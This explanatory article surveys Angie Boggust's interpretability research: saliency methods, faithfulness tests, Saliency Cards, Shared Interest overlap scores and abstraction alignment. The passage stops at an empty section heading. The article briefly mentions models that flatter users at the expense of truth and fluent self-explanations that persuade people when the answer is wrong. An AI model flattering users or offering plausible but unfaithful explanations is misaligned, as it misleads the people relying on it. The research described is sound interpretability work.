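# Angie Boggust on judging and communicating explanations of AI models

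## Who is Angie Boggust, and what is the dispute about explaining AI models?

Angie Boggust is a computer scientist who works on artificial intelligence and human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. Her research is about interpretability methods, which are techniques for finding out how a trained AI model reaches its outputs. Many of these methods exist because a modern model computes its outputs from millions or billions of numbers learned in training, called weights, and nobody can tell the reason for an output by looking at the weights directly. Boggust's papers are mostly about what happens after such a method has been run, when a radiologist or an engineer has to decide what the result means and whether to rely on it.

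Boggust earned bachelor's and master's degrees in computer science at MIT and stayed for a doctorate with Arvind Satyanarayan, who leads the Visualization Group at CSAIL, MIT's computer science and AI laboratory. MIT CSAIL's *Angie W. Boggust*, a profile last updated in July 2024, describes her as a PhD candidate and mentions internships at IBM Research and Apple. The Shared Interest project began during a summer at IBM under Hendrik Strobelt, according to MIT News' *Does this artificial intelligence think like a human?* Four Apple researchers co-wrote her most recent paper, which still listed her affiliation as MIT CSAIL in October 2025.

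Boggust's main line of work consists of four papers. Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2021), in *Shared Interest*, measured how much the parts of an input that mattered to a model overlap with the parts that people had marked as relevant. Boggust, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Saliency Cards*, proposed a short standard document explaining how an interpretability method works and how it scored on published tests. Boggust, Bang and colleagues (2024), in *Abstraction Alignment*, compared a model's confusions with a map of human concepts that runs from specific to general, such as oak, tree, plant. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, described patterns inside language models in a small formal language instead of free-form English. These dates are for first release; the first three papers reached conferences in 2022, 2023 and 2025. Boggust also co-authored LeGrad, a 2025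 technique for explaining vision transformers, a common type of image model (ML Anthology, *Boggust, Angie*).

All of this is joint work. *Saliency Cards* lists Boggust and Harini Suresh, then an MIT postdoc, as equal contributors, so its arguments are as much Suresh's as Boggust's. Boggust speaks alone in the interviews that MIT News ran about *Shared Interest* and *Saliency Cards*, so they are the best guide to her personal views.

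### Two meanings of "alignment"

According to her MIT profile, Boggust's research aims to improve "human-AI alignment", a phrase that can mislead readers from AI safety, where alignment usually concerns goals and values. In the talk *Alignment and Interpretability*, the interpretability researcher Been Kim (2023) used a typical definition, in which alignment means fitting an AI system to human values so that people can count on it to act as they believe it should.

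In Boggust's papers, the phrase means agreement between a model's reasoning or concepts and people's. *Shared Interest* measures that agreement against ground truth annotations, the parts of an input that people marked as relevant, such as a box around the dog in a photo. *Abstraction Alignment* is part of a research programme on "representational alignment", which measures how similar two systems' internal representations are. Boggust and colleagues cannot observe either set of representations directly, so they use the model's outputs as a proxy for its representations and a published hierarchy of concepts as a proxy for the human ones.

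A model could do very well on such measures and still serve a bad purpose. A face-recognition system that attends to the same facial details as people do is no safer when a secret police force uses it. A harmless model, meanwhile, may rely on cues no person would think of. The two senses sometimes overlap. *Abstraction Alignment* mentions, among the misalignments that interpretability might expose, a tendency to flatter the user at the expense of truth, which is also a failure in the wider sense.

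Boggust has taken part in at least one public discussion of the wider sense. The schedule of NEMI (2024), the New England Mechanistic Interpretability workshop, lists her on a panel titled "How mechanistic interpretability can help keep AI safe and beneficial", with David Krueger and Hadas Orgad, and with Max Tegmark as moderator. The workshop took place on 19 August 2024 at Northeastern University in Boston. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out a model's internal computations.

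### How saliency methods work

Much of the argument about explanations has been about saliency methods, a family of interpretability methods that score how much each part of an input mattered to the model's output. For example, when an image model labels a photo of a dog on a lawn "dog", a saliency method gives every pixel a score. Software usually displays the scores as a heatmap over the photo, called a saliency map. If the dog's head is bright and the lawn is dark, the pixels of the head mattered to the label and those of the lawn did not. For text, the method scores words instead of pixels.

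Here $x$ is the photo, $x_i$ is its $i$-th pixel and $f(x)$ is the model's score for the label "dog". Every saliency method uses $f$ and $x$ to compute one number per pixel. But "mattered" can mean several things, and different methods measure different ones.

The simplest method, vanilla gradients, computes how much the dog score would change if one pixel changed very slightly, which is the derivative $\partial f / \partial x_i$. It does this for every pixel and uses the results as the map. It is fast and has no settings to tune, but it tends to spread importance over many pixels, which makes the map noisy.

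LIME perturbs the input instead. It cuts the photo into a few dozen patches of similar colour, makes many copies with random patches hidden, and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a simple linear formula that predicts the dog score from which patches are visible, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. Each patch's coefficient in that formula is its importance. When Boggust and colleagues ran LIME for *Shared Interest*, they used 1,000 copies per image and kept the five patches that raised the model's score most. LIME needs no access to the model's internals, so it works on a model that a company offers only through a website. But because it hides patches at random, two runs on the same photo can give different maps.

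Integrated gradients compares the photo with a blank baseline, usually an all-black image. It fades gradually from the baseline $x'$ to the photo, adds up the gradients along the way, and multiplies by how far each pixel has travelled:

$$\text{importance}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

A pixel that is black in the photo is identical to the baseline, so the first factor, $x_i - x'_i$, is zero, and the pixel gets zero importance regardless of how the model used it. This may be harmless in a dog photo, but dark pixels in an X-ray can mark a fracture. Boggust used this case in MIT News' *New tool helps people choose the right method for evaluating AI models* to show how a default setting can mislead a clinician.

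These methods can disagree even when all of them are implemented correctly. Suppose the dog score depends on two patches, the ears and the muzzle, and either one is enough: $f = \min(1, e + m)$, where $e$ and $m$ run from 0 (blacked out) to 1 (fully visible). In the actual photo, both equal 1. Slightly dimming either patch doesn't change the score, because the other is enough, so the gradient map gives both patches zero. Integrated gradients, starting from black, gives each patch one half. LIME also gives each patch one half if it weights all the copies equally, and less if it favours copies close to the original. Someone who looked only at the gradient map would conclude that neither the ears nor the muzzle affected the label.

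### Faithfulness and the sanity checks

Disagreements like that one made people ask which map to believe, and the usual answer was the most faithful one. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did. It became the standard because people look at a saliency map to learn about the model, and a map can look sensible while being wrong about it. If a model has called a skin lesion cancerous because of a stray mark on the photograph, a map that highlights the lesion will wrongly reassure the doctor. When Boggust and colleagues interviewed people who work with saliency methods, many began by naming faithfulness as the ideal.

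Testing for it is harder because there is normally no independent record of the model's real reasons to check a map against. Researchers have to test indirectly, commonly by altering the pixels that the map scores highly to see whether the model's output changes a lot, then altering the low-scoring pixels to see whether it barely changes.

The best-known indirect test comes from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, which Julius Adebayo and colleagues published in 2018. One check erases whatever the model learned about dogs by replacing its trained weights with random numbers, then computes the saliency map again. If the new map still shows a neat outline of the dog, the outline must have come from the photo rather than from what the model learned. This would happen if the method were just tracing edges. A related check trains a model on shuffled labels, so that there is nothing sensible to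 learn, and looks for a change in the map.

These checks can rule out a method for some purposes, but they cannot show that a method is sound. If a method's maps don't change when the model's weights do, it is no use for studying what the model has learned. But maps that do change may still be uninformative, since a program that turned the weights into meaningless speckle would also pass.

The tests also disagree with each other. In the toy case, blacking out the ears leaves the dog score at 1, so a test that deletes one patch at a time counts against the maps that gave the ears half the credit. But adding the ears to a black image raises the score from 0 to 1, so a test that works this way counts against the gradient map, which gave them no credit. Both tests are reasonable attempts to measure faithfulness. Their disagreement seems to be what Boggust had in mind when she told MIT News that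 faithfulness is not black-and-white, since a method may do well on one test and fail another. A map that credited the lawn would still fail both tests, as it should.

Recent work suggests that explanations are still hard to evaluate. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) describes, among other cases, an attempt to have people judge several methods for explaining a ResNet, a standard image model, on photos of animals. The researchers ran an online survey of students and research staff with varying experience of AI. They had to standardise how each method's output was drawn, because otherwise respondents might be rating the colour scheme. They also had to ask which anatomical parts people consider important for recognising each animal. They concluded that the simple satisfaction questionnaires common in the literature are not good enough, and that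 studies with people need careful planning. This is evidence that it is hard to measure what explanations do for people, but it does not address the older doubts about faithfulness.

### True to the model, or useful to the person?

Josh Batson, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, said in an interview with Lawfare that an explanation is a story that makes sense to people and need not be causally correct, whereas interpretability research prioritizes what is "mechanistically correct". Someone who takes that view will want to check whether a map is true before asking whether anyone finds it helpful, and the stray mark on the skin photo is a good reason to do so. A false explanation that people like is worse than none, because it gives them confidence they should not have.

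The reply is that no explanation a person could use can be completely accurate. A printout of all the model's weights would be complete, but it wouldn't explain anything to a radiologist. Any map simple enough to read omits some information, and Boggust and colleagues argue in *Saliency Cards* that what it should keep depends on who is reading it and why.

Boggust's papers moved towards this reply over time. In *Shared Interest*, Boggust and colleagues called testing the fidelity of saliency methods critical research, but set it aside as "orthogonal" to their own concern that even a perfectly accurate method explains only one input at a time. A year later, *Saliency Cards* addressed the question and called faithfulness too broad a goal for judging methods. Neither paper treats accuracy as optional. In the MIT News interview about *Shared Interest*, Boggust warned that the technique inherits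 any bias or inaccuracy in the saliency methods it uses.

Hardly anyone in this dispute defends explanations that are useful but false, and it is easy to say that explanations should be both useful and faithful. The harder disagreement is over what faithfulness is. If it is a single property, researchers could in principle rank the methods once, and everybody should use the winner. If it is several separate properties, as the conflicting tests suggest, a method can be accurate in the respects one person needs and inaccurate in those another needs, so the choice of method has to start from the task.

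## How should people judge and choose an explanation method?

Boggust, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Faithfulness*, the first version of *Saliency Cards*, argued that faithfulness is "not a productive goal" for saliency methods. Their argument has three premises:

1. A saliency map has to leave information out, or nobody could read it.
2. What a map should keep depends on what its reader wants to do with it.
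3. Readers want to do different things. A radiologist may be checking one diagnosis while an engineer compares two versions of a model.

Boggust and colleagues concluded that no method is best for everyone and that there is no test every method must pass. The second conclusion broke with earlier work by Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced integrated gradients in 2017 and proposed axioms, meaning properties that every acceptable method should have. One axiom, completeness, requires the scores in a map to add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on a neutral baseline. Boggust and colleagues instead treated such properties as ones a user may trade away.

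The premises support the first half of the conclusion well. The second half also needs the premise that the different purposes share no requirement. An obvious candidate for a shared requirement is that a map should depend on the model it is supposed to explain, but Boggust and colleagues did not insist even on that. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that keeps only positive contributions, does poorly on tests of whether its maps respond to changes in the model. They suggested that someone who wants to compare inputs, not models, might still choose it. This is hard to accept, because if a method draws much the same map after someone has scrambled the model's weights, a difference between its maps of two photos may reflect only a difference between the photos.

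### Three parts of faithfulness

In place of one broad standard, *Saliency Cards* has three narrower ones.

A map has input sensitivity if it reflects how the model responds to changes in the input. Under one definition, the map should stay the same when a change to the photo doesn't affect the model's output. Under another, if two photos differ in a single pixel and the model gives them different outputs, that pixel must get a nonzero score. Boggust and colleagues illustrated the idea with a photo of a salt shaker. After an attacker added a watermark, the model labelled the photo "water jug", and a method called Grad-CAM correctly marked the watermark as the most important part.

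Label sensitivity describes whether the map reflects the labels the model learned from. The shuffled-label check from 2018 tests this.

A method has model sensitivity if its map changes when the model changes in a way that matters. The 2018 check that randomises the weights tests for this. An engineer who compares a model before and after extra training needs this property most, because a method without it could make two different models look the same.

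Splitting faithfulness this way makes the conflicts between tests easier to understand. Boggust and colleagues compiled 33 published evaluations of saliency methods. Fifteen test input sensitivity, eight test model sensitivity and only two test label sensitivity. The other eight concern how a map looks to people. One of the input sensitivity tests is called "faithfulness", so a researcher who reported a good score on it could easily leave readers thinking that the method was faithful in every respect.

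### What is on a card

Boggust and colleagues based their cards on the "model cards" and "datasheets" that other researchers had proposed for models and datasets. They drew the ten attributes on each card from 25 papers introducing methods and the 33 evaluations.

| Group | Attribute | What a reader learns from it |
|---|---|---|
| Methodology | Determinism | Whether two runs on the same input give the same map |
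| | Hyperparameter dependence | Which settings the user must choose, and how much they matter |
| | Model agnosticism | What kind of model, and what access to it, the method needs |
| | Computational efficiency | How long a map takes to compute |
| | Semantic directness | How easy it is to understand what the scores stand for |
| Sensitivity | Input sensitivity | Whether the map tracks the model's response to changes in the input |
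| | Label sensitivity | Whether the map tracks changes in the training labels |
| | Model sensitivity | Whether the map tracks meaningful changes in the model |
| Perceptibility | Minimality | How few parts of the input stand out |
| | Perceptual correspondence | Whether the map looks meaningful only when the model has found something |

Some of the entries are simple facts, such as how long a method takes to run. Boggust and colleagues timed the methods on one ordinary photo, using a standard image model and one graphics processor. Vanilla gradients took on the order of 0.01 seconds, integrated gradients 0.1 seconds, and LIME 10 seconds. Other entries involve judgment, because the team graded published test results as pass, fail or inconclusive. They acknowledged that these grades can be subjective, for example when an evaluation only shows that one method beat another.

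Boggust told MIT News that, when comparing methods, the team could not find one that was both fast and usable on any model, and wondered whether the two goals conflict in theory. The trade-off may be smaller than this suggests, because in the team's own timings RISE, which needs no access to a model's internals, took about as long as integrated gradients.

### A black baseline on an X-ray

The "hyperparameter dependence" entry can matter to a patient. For example, integrated gradients uses a black baseline by default, which gives black pixels no importance. It can therefore give no importance to a fracture, which often appears on an X-ray as a black line through pale bone.

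Suppose a model detects fractures by contrast. Its fracture score is $f = b - c$, where $b$ is the brightness of the bone on either side of the line and $c$ is the brightness of the line itself, both running from 0 (black) to 1 (white). In a patient with a clear fracture, $b = 0.9$ and $c = 0$, so the score is 0.9. Because this $f$ is so simple, its gradient is the same everywhere, $+1$ for $b$ and $-1$ for $c$. Integrated gradients therefore multiplies each gradient by the distance from the baseline:

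$$\text{black baseline:}\quad b \to (0.9 - 0)\times 1 = 0.9, \qquad c \to (0 - 0)\times(-1) = 0$$

$$\text{white baseline:}\quad b \to (0.9 - 1)\times 1 = -0.1, \qquad c \to (0 - 1)\times(-1) = 1$$

The black baseline gives the healthy bone all the credit and the fracture none, while the white baseline gives the fracture all the credit and the bone a slightly negative score. Both maps satisfy completeness because each map's scores add up to 0.9, so users can't choose between them using that axiom. A white baseline isn't always better, because the method then gives no credit to anything pure white, which on an X-ray could be a piece of metal.

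The black default can also make a map show a pattern that the model never learned. Boggust and colleagues ran integrated gradients on a model with random weights, which had learned nothing. The map still showed a recognisable pattern because the photo had near-black regions. The map from vanilla gradients looked random.

A card for integrated gradients lists the baseline as a setting and describes its effect, so a hospital could notice the problem before using the method. The hospital could then choose a better baseline, which takes time and a good understanding of the scans, or choose a method without that setting. Boggust and colleagues preferred a method without the setting when a software vendor, rather than someone who knows the images, would do the tuning.

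### What nine users wanted

Boggust and colleagues tested the cards in interviews with nine people, from developers of saliency methods to a radiologist who had never heard of such methods. (MIT News gives the number as eight.) The interviewers explained each attribute with a definition and an example, such as a skin lesion or a handwritten digit. Participants then said whether each attribute was essential, nice to have, or unimportant for their work.

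Before they saw the cards, participants struggled to keep up with new methods and tended to pick popular ones. The cards let them compare methods by their properties, but they found it hard to compare methods that different researchers had tested differently. One participant wanted something more specific than published results: "I want to see the metrics on that specific use case."

The radiologist called minimality unimportant, although developers often suppose that clinicians want a clean map with a few bright spots. This radiologist was used to noise in medical images, which helps in judging how uncertain a measurement is. MIT News went slightly further and reported that the clinician preferred some noise. Three radiologists interviewed earlier, for the first version of the paper, had expressed similar views. A map with no background noise could look more certain than it is, while a method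 that gives a different map on each run would be unfamiliar and confusing. Boggust and colleagues therefore suggested that vanilla gradients, which are noisy but repeatable, might suit X-rays better than LIME.

Boggust told MIT News that no two participants had the same priorities, even when they had the same job. This finding is weaker than it sounds because there are $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ ways to sort ten attributes into three groups, so even people who largely agreed would rarely sort them identically.

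The individual ratings show more agreement about faithfulness than the headline finding suggests. Eight participants rated the three kinds of sensitivity. The interviewers asked the radiologist about only five attributes, which did not include any kind of sensitivity.

| | Essential | Nice to have | Unimportant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label sensitivity | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Model sensitivity | 6 | 1 | 1 |
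| Input sensitivity | 5 | 1 | 2 |

By contrast, five of the same eight called computational efficiency unimportant, and three said the same of minimality. Nobody called hyperparameter dependence unimportant either, so the agreement wasn't limited to faithfulness. Eight people is a tiny sample, but their ratings are weak evidence that users' needs differ too much for any common standard. They fit better with a two-layer standard in which nearly everyone needs the map to respond to the model and its training, but people differ over speed and appearance.

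The one participant who called model sensitivity unimportant, a developer of saliency methods, also doubted that anyone can test it. The usual test is to randomise a layer of the model and check whether the map changes, but some layers may be redundant. If the model works just as well without a layer, an accurate map should stay the same when that layer is randomised, and the method would wrongly fail the test. In response, Boggust and colleagues suggested that model sensitivity might need splitting into narrower attributes. The participant's objection is weaker for a test that randomises every layer, because a model with entirely random weights has lost whatever it learned.

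### Explanations that please and mislead

Users who choose methods by their own needs may choose the ones whose explanations match what they already expect. They would then be rewarding what researchers on language models call plausibility. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separated plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. An explanation can have either one without the other. They described a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's real reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case.

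The problem is more pressing now that language models explain their own answers in fluent prose. According to *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on these self-explanations, recent experiments show that people often find them persuasive even when the answer is wrong. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) calls the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue.

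Boggust's approach partly protects against this. Perceptual correspondence is on the card because a map can look meaningful when the model is guessing, and a user who reads the sensitivity entries will see which tests a method has failed. But the user can still ignore those failures. Some of the tests on the card even favor plausible maps, because they score a map by how much it overlaps with what people have marked, a practice the paper itself warns about.

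The literature on plausibility also supports Boggust in part. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that the value of each property depends on the application, which is close to her own view, and notes that researchers have no agreed measure of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, still treats this as an open problem and notes that conclusions can vary across tasks and models. Users would therefore find it hard to meet a demand that they pick the most faithful method. A judge or a doctor could much more easily follow a rule against using methods that have failed the basic checks, and the cards contain the information needed to do so.

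### Preferences and uptake

All the participants said in interviews that the cards helped them set priorities and compare methods, but the study also did not measure whether they then chose better methods or made fewer mistakes. A radiologist who is comfortable with a noisy map may not read X-rays more accurately with it. To test whether the cards improve decisions, researchers would have to give them to some users and not to others, then compare the decisions of the two groups.

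Few people outside the team seem to have adopted the cards. Boggust and colleagues hoped that developers would document their own methods and add the results to a public repository, and Boggust described the cards to MIT News as "living documents". In July 2026, the MIT Visualization Group's GitHub page showed 19 stars (users' bookmarks) and one fork (the copy an outsider normally makes before contributing). In February 2026, the repository's front page still had an appeal from Boggust and colleagues for someone to run input sensitivity tests on a method called XRAI, because nobody had. This evidence doesn't show how many cards the team itself has added since 2023. Wide adoption matters more for a documentation standard than for most research, because users can only compare the methods that have cards.

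### Valuing an explanation by the decision it improves

One participant wanted results for a specific use case. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) have since tried to meet that need in *Explanations are a Means to an End*. They value an explanation by how much it could improve a stated decision. Researchers using their method must specify the possible states of the world, the available actions, and a score for each combination. In their example, a physician decides whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy that finds disease scores 1, an unnecessary one scores 0, and no biopsy scores 0.5.

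The starting point is a gap between two averages:

$$\Delta = R_X - R_\varnothing$$

Here $R_\varnothing$ is the best average score someone can get by treating every patient alike, and $R_X$ is the best they can get by making perfect use of all the information about each patient. Suppose that 40% of patients have the disease. Ordering a biopsy for everybody averages 0.4 and ordering none averages 0.5, so $R_\varnothing = 0.5$. If the scans revealed the disease perfectly, an ideal physician would order biopsies only for the patients who have it and average $0.4 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.7$. The gap is 0.2, so no explanation could raise the average score by more than that for someone who already makes the best blanket choice. With real chest X-rays and patient records, Guo and colleagues estimated the gap at about 0.12.

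The formula doesn't include the explanation itself. A saliency map is computed from the input and the model's output, so an ideal reasoner who already had both would learn nothing from it. Explanations can help only because people don't extract everything from the information they have. Guo and colleagues therefore add two measures. The "human-complementary" value is how much could still be gained beyond the information already in people's unaided decisions. The "behavioral" value is how much people's scores actually change when researchers give the explanation to a randomly chosen group of them.

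In one test, they trained two small language models, one on toxic comments and one on harmless ones. A judge saw a piece of text and one model's continuation of it, and had to decide whether that model had been trained on toxic comments. The explanation was a list of one to five model features, which are directions in a model's internal activity that respond to recognisable patterns, each described in plain English. Three features were enough in principle, because a list of three held nearly all the useful information. But the judge's accuracy did not improve with one or two features, and it rose by 2 percentage points with three and by 4 with five.

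In that experiment, the language model Qwen3-14B wrote the descriptions and also served as the judge in place of people. The result shows that useful information can go unused, but it doesn't measure what human auditors would gain.

Guo and colleagues also reanalysed two studies with human participants. In one, people judged the sentiment of product reviews, and explanations made almost no difference. Guo and colleagues suggest this was because the explanations contained very little that people's own judgments had missed. A pilot study without explanations could have revealed this in advance, which is an advantage over a card, since a card has no entry for what its user already knows.

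In the other study, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that mattered to the model raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 13), and highlighting random words raised it by 7 (3 to 10). Guo and colleagues hold that faithfulness is neither necessary nor sufficient for an explanation to help, and the random highlights are a clear example of help without faithfulness. But anyone who took the random words for the model's reasons was misled about the model, and may later misjudge whether to trust it on a different kind of review. The method can measure that harm only if the researcher includes the later decision in the task.

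## Can agreement between human and model reasoning be measured?

Even a well-chosen saliency method produces only one map at a time. A dermatologist who wants to know whether a model generally relies on the lesion can't read thousands of maps, and a handful could easily mislead. In *Shared Interest* and later in *Abstraction Alignment*, Boggust proposes writing down what people would expect a model to rely on, then computing how well the model matches those expectations across a whole dataset.

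### Scoring an overlap

*Shared Interest* compares two sets. $G$ is the ground truth annotation, such as the pixels in a box around a dog. $S$ contains the parts that a saliency method picks out as important to the model. Most saliency methods score every pixel, so the analyst has to choose a cutoff to get a set. With vanilla gradients, for example, Boggust and colleagues kept the pixels that scored more than one standard deviation above the map's average. They then computed three scores, each between 0 and 1:

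$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|G \cap S|}{|G \cup S|}, \qquad \text{ground truth coverage} = \frac{|G \cap S|}{|G|}, \qquad \text{saliency coverage} = \frac{|G \cap S|}{|S|}$$

IoU stands for "intersection over union". Suppose people marked 100 pixels as dog, the saliency method picked out 50, and 40 pixels are in both sets. The two sets together cover 110 pixels, so IoU is $40/110 = 0.36$. Ground truth coverage is $40/100 = 0.40$ and saliency coverage is $40/50 = 0.80$. Most of the pixels the model relied on were part of the dog, but they covered less than half of it.

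IoU alone would not show this. If the model had relied on all 100 dog pixels and 175 pixels of lawn, IoU would also be 0.36 ($100/275$), but ground truth coverage would be 1 and saliency coverage only 0.36.

Boggust and colleagues combined the scores with whether the model's answer was right, which gave them eight patterns:

| Overlap | Model is right | Model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The two sets nearly coincide (high IoU) | Human aligned | Confuser |
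| The model uses only part of the marked area (high saliency coverage, low ground truth coverage) | Sufficient subset | Insufficient subset |
| The model uses the marked area and its surroundings (high ground truth coverage, low saliency coverage) | Context dependent | Context confusion |
| The two sets barely overlap (low IoU) | Sufficient context | Distractor |

The dog above is a sufficient subset if the model labelled it correctly. In one of the paper's examples, a model recognised a tractor mainly from its tyre. In a case of sufficient context, the model identified a snowmobile from a helmet, which would not work for a snowmobile without a rider. Some of the model's "mistakes" were problems with the data. One confuser was a photo labelled "moped" that the model called "motor scooter". In a distractor, another photo labelled "moped", the model named the church in the background.

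### A dermatologist and a file of beer reviews

Boggust and colleagues tried the patterns with a dermatologist and a model that classified photos of skin lesions as malignant or benign. The model's accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 82%. The dataset's lesion outlines served as $G$, and LIME supplied $S$.

The dermatologist began to trust the model after seeing it correctly classify malignant lesions by relying on the lesions themselves. In the context-dependent cases, the model also used the skin around the lesion, which interested the dermatologist because cancerous cells can lie beyond the visible edge. But in many other photos, the model ignored the lesion and relied on distant skin or on artifacts that appeared only in the benign images. After about 30 minutes, the dermatologist concluded, "I would discard the model."

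Accuracy on this dataset could not have exposed the problem, because the artifacts did predict the right answer there. The example supports the method well, but it involved one doctor and no comparison with another way of reviewing the model. The verdict also depended on LIME's maps. A more direct check would be to erase the artifacts and see whether the diagnoses change. Interpreting the surrounding skin took medical knowledge as well as the scores, and the dermatologist counted it in the model's favour in one pattern and against it in another.

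The second user was a machine learning researcher who had helped to invent a saliency method called SIS, which looks for a small set of words that is enough on its own to keep a model confident in its answer. The researcher had earlier tested SIS on beer reviews in which people had marked the sentences about the beer's appearance. In 45 minutes with *Shared Interest*, the researcher found reviews where the model predicted a high score for appearance from the word "beautiful" alone. The researcher also found incomplete or incorrect annotations that they had missed when skimming an unsorted file of the reviews.

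The scores also work without existing annotations. In a third demonstration, the user brushes over part of a photo and the program lists the classes whose saliency maps best match the brushed area. On a photo of a person with an otterhound, brushing the hat returned "sombrero", "cowboy hat" and "bonnet". Brushing the hand returned "cleaver", "notebook" and "space bar", which suggests the model may associate those objects with the hands that often hold or touch them.

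### What a low score can mean

A low score has at least three possible causes. The model may have used other evidence, like the snowmobile helmet. The saliency method may have misreported what the model used, as Boggust warned. Or the annotation may be wrong, as in some of the beer reviews.

Even a careful annotation usually marks only the object, not the context a person needs to recognise it. Boggust and colleagues give the example of a hockey puck, which a person might not be able to tell from any other black disc without seeing the rink or a player. A model that used the rink to identify the puck, as people do, would get a lower score.

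High scores can also mislead. A model that recognises apples only by their redness would rely entirely on apple pixels but fail on green apples.

These ambiguities matter most when researchers use the scores to judge a saliency method. In *Saliency Cards*, Boggust and colleagues warned that researchers can use human annotations to evaluate a method only when they know the model relies on the annotated parts. Otherwise, an accurate method gets a lower score for correctly showing that the model used something else.

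The beer study came before that warning and is only partly consistent with it. Most of the words that SIS selected were inside the marked sentences, and the researcher took this as a sign that SIS was capturing meaningful information. But the study did not start from a model known to rely on those sentences, and in some reviews the SIS results indicated that the model didn't. The overlap was therefore weak evidence for SIS. The researcher had a better reason to trust SIS, because it keeps only words that are enough to give the model 85% confidence. The weakness of the overlap evidence doesn't affect the discovery of the bad annotations, which anyone can confirm by reading the reviews.

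### The score depends on the settings

The cutoff can change the pattern even when the model and the map stay the same. Suppose the analyst loosens the cutoff for the dog photo so that $S$ grows from 50 pixels to 150, of which 90 are dog. Ground truth coverage rises from 0.40 to 0.90, and saliency coverage falls from 0.80 to 0.60. The model, which seemed to rely on part of the dog, now seems to rely on the dog and its surroundings.

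Boggust and colleagues therefore say that scores should be compared only when they come from the same saliency method and the same way of setting the cutoff. *Attention IoU* (2025), which looks for biases in a dataset of celebrity faces, avoids the cutoff by using a version of IoU that works directly on continuous maps.

The analyst still influences the results when there is no cutoff. In *Unpacking the Evaluators*, Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia (2026) compared four saliency methods using several overlap scores and four forms of annotation: the full region, its boundary, a box and a point. They computed every score with and without a cutoff. On simple synthetic images, the two versions gave fairly similar rankings, with a rank correlation of 0.67, where 1 means identical order. On chest CT scans, the correlation was −0.17, and the form of annotation that fitted best changed for three of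 the four methods. They concluded that a high score doesn't establish that an explanation is faithful or useful.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use a single number to certify a model. It matters less for the original purpose of *Shared Interest*, which was to sort images so that a person can find the odd ones.

### Testing the score against a known answer

In *Explanation Alignment* (2024), Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan extended the use of overlap scores from sorting cases to certifying models. They averaged the scores over a whole dataset and proposed reporting the result next to accuracy. They also tested the approach in cases where they knew what the model had learned.

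The researchers added a coloured square to the corner of images of handwritten digits. They trained one model on images in which the colour identified the digit, and another on images with random colours. Both were at least 98% accurate on test images in which the colour identified the digit. But the most important pixel was inside the digit in only 4.8% of images for the first model, compared with 69.9% for the second. When the researchers randomised the colours, the first model's accuracy fell to 46%, which confirmed that it had been relying on the square. The average score had revealed the shortcut without anyone having to guess what it was. This shortcut was easy to detect, though, because the square was well away from the digit. A shortcut inside the marked area, like the redness of the apple, could go unnoticed.

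A second experiment shows how much measured agreement depends on what people mark. Bang and colleagues trained a model to detect smiles on photos in which smiling people nearly always had black hair. The model's most important pixel was never in the mouth. They then trained three models on photos without that bias, and all three reached 92–93% accuracy. The most important pixel was in the mouth in 84% of photos for one of these models, but in only 0.2% for another, which had it in the nose in 54%. Someone who had marked only the mouth could hardly have told this last model from the one with the hair bias, even though people can also recognise a smile from the rest of the face.

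Agreement with people is also a poor guide to performance. Among 195 image models, Bang and colleagues found accurate ones with low agreement and inaccurate ones with high agreement. They expected agreement to predict how well a model adapted to a new set of images, but it did not. They suggested that the new images may have been too simple to need human-like reasoning. In language, *To what extent do human explanations of model behavior align* (Prasad, Nie and colleagues, 2020) similarly found that accuracy did not predict how well a model's important words matched people's explanations. *ExSum* (2022) argues that for some models a correct explanation should score low on agreement.

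People don't agree perfectly with each other. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares models' attention with where people looked, and reports each score as a percentage of a ceiling set by agreement among people. This is better than treating one annotation as the truth. It also shows that a high score can require little reasoning, because in one of the two viewing tasks, a mask that marked the people in each photo reached 98% of the ceiling.

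### Comparing concepts instead of pixels

*Abstraction Alignment* tries to capture how human concepts relate, for example that an oak is more like a maple than like a bus. A box around an oak can't express this, so the paper uses a map of human concepts called an abstraction graph.

An image model gives each class a probability. Boggust and colleagues place the classes on the graph and add up their probabilities to get one for each broader category. They then measure how uncertain the model is at each level by its entropy:

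$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Entropy is zero when one option has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Alignment, which the paper calls "abstraction match", is the average drop in entropy from one level to the next over many images.

Suppose a model gives 60% to oak and 20% each to maple and willow. At the level of species, the entropy is

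$$-(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.2\ln 0.2) \approx 0.95 \text{ nats.}$$

One level up, all the probability belongs to "trees", so the entropy falls by 0.95 to 0. If the same 60/20/20 split is over elephant, mushroom and bus, the entropy stays at 0.95 because these belong to three different categories. The first model's uncertainty is only about the species, while the second's extends to what kind of thing is in the photo.

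The formula doesn't use the correct answer, so the split over three trees would still get the full fall of 0.95 if the photo showed a bus. The measure also depends on the model being unsure, because a confident model has no entropy to remove. Boggust and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is of limited use when a model is confidently correct, and the same is true when a model is confidently wrong.

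### What the image model confused

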